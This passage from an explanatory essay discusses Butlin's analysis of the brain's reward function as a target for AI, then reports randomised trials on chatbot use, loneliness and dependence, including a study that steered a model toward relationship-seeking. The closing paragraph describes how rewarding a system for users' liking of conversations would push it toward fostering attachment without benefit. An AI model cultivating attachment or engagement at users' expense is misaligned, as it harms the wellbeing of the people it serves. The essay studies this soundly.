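Butlin considers a different target, the reward function in a person's own brain, meaning the innate disposition to treat some things as good and others as bad when learning what to value. It scores food, sex and some kinds of social contact positively, and injury and illness negatively. It doesn't include ice cream, books or particular friends, because people have to learn to value them.

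His test is whether a life that scored highly would be good for the person living it. If high social reward requires real friends and family, such a life would include good relationships, plenty of food and little physical suffering. The person would presumably be happy as a result. The goods most likely to be missing are the perfectionist ones, such as knowledge and achievement.

A high-reward life might even involve acquiring knowledge and developing abilities. Psychologists argue that people are motivated to explore, play and learn for the sake of it, and some computer scientists partly explain this by proposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. However, a machine could easily provide a lifetime of such progress through a video game that gets harder as the player improves, making the player extremely good at that game.

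Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism. In the standard theory, the learner receives reward from outside. But a person's brain has to produce its own reward signals from what it perceives, so the learner in the theory corresponds to only part of the person. Stimulating the rest of the brain could then create a high-reward life without friends or food, which is the same problem as the delusion box.

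It is also uncertain whether pleasure is the reward or only signals it. A life in the experience machine scores very highly in the first case, but may not in the second. A person may not have a single reward function either, since people seem to learn values through several systems, which might reward different things. If two of these systems rank the same pair of lives differently, somebody has to decide which system counts before a machine can maximise the person's reward. Reward functions may also be a poor model of how people choose.

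### Chatbots, enjoyment and loneliness

Chatbots allow a modest test of whether pleasant experiences leave people better off. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks in one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

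Random assignment supports causal conclusions about the differences between those groups. The first version of the paper reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that the advantage shrank with heavy use. A revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

The clearest result is that participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, and they spent less time with other people. Heavy use may have caused some of this, but lonely people may also talk to chatbots more. Comparing people who started out equally lonely doesn't fully rule this out, because someone whose month went badly might have turned to the chatbot for comfort. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one. It also relied on people's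 own reports and lasted only four weeks.

In later trials with about 3,500 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating enjoyment from benefit. They altered a language model's internal activity to vary, at random, how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. Because the strength was random, these differences are evidence that it affected both appeal and attachment. Yet a month of extensive use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. Rewarding a system for how much people liked each conversation would therefore tend to make it moderately relationship-seeking, whether or not this did its users any good.
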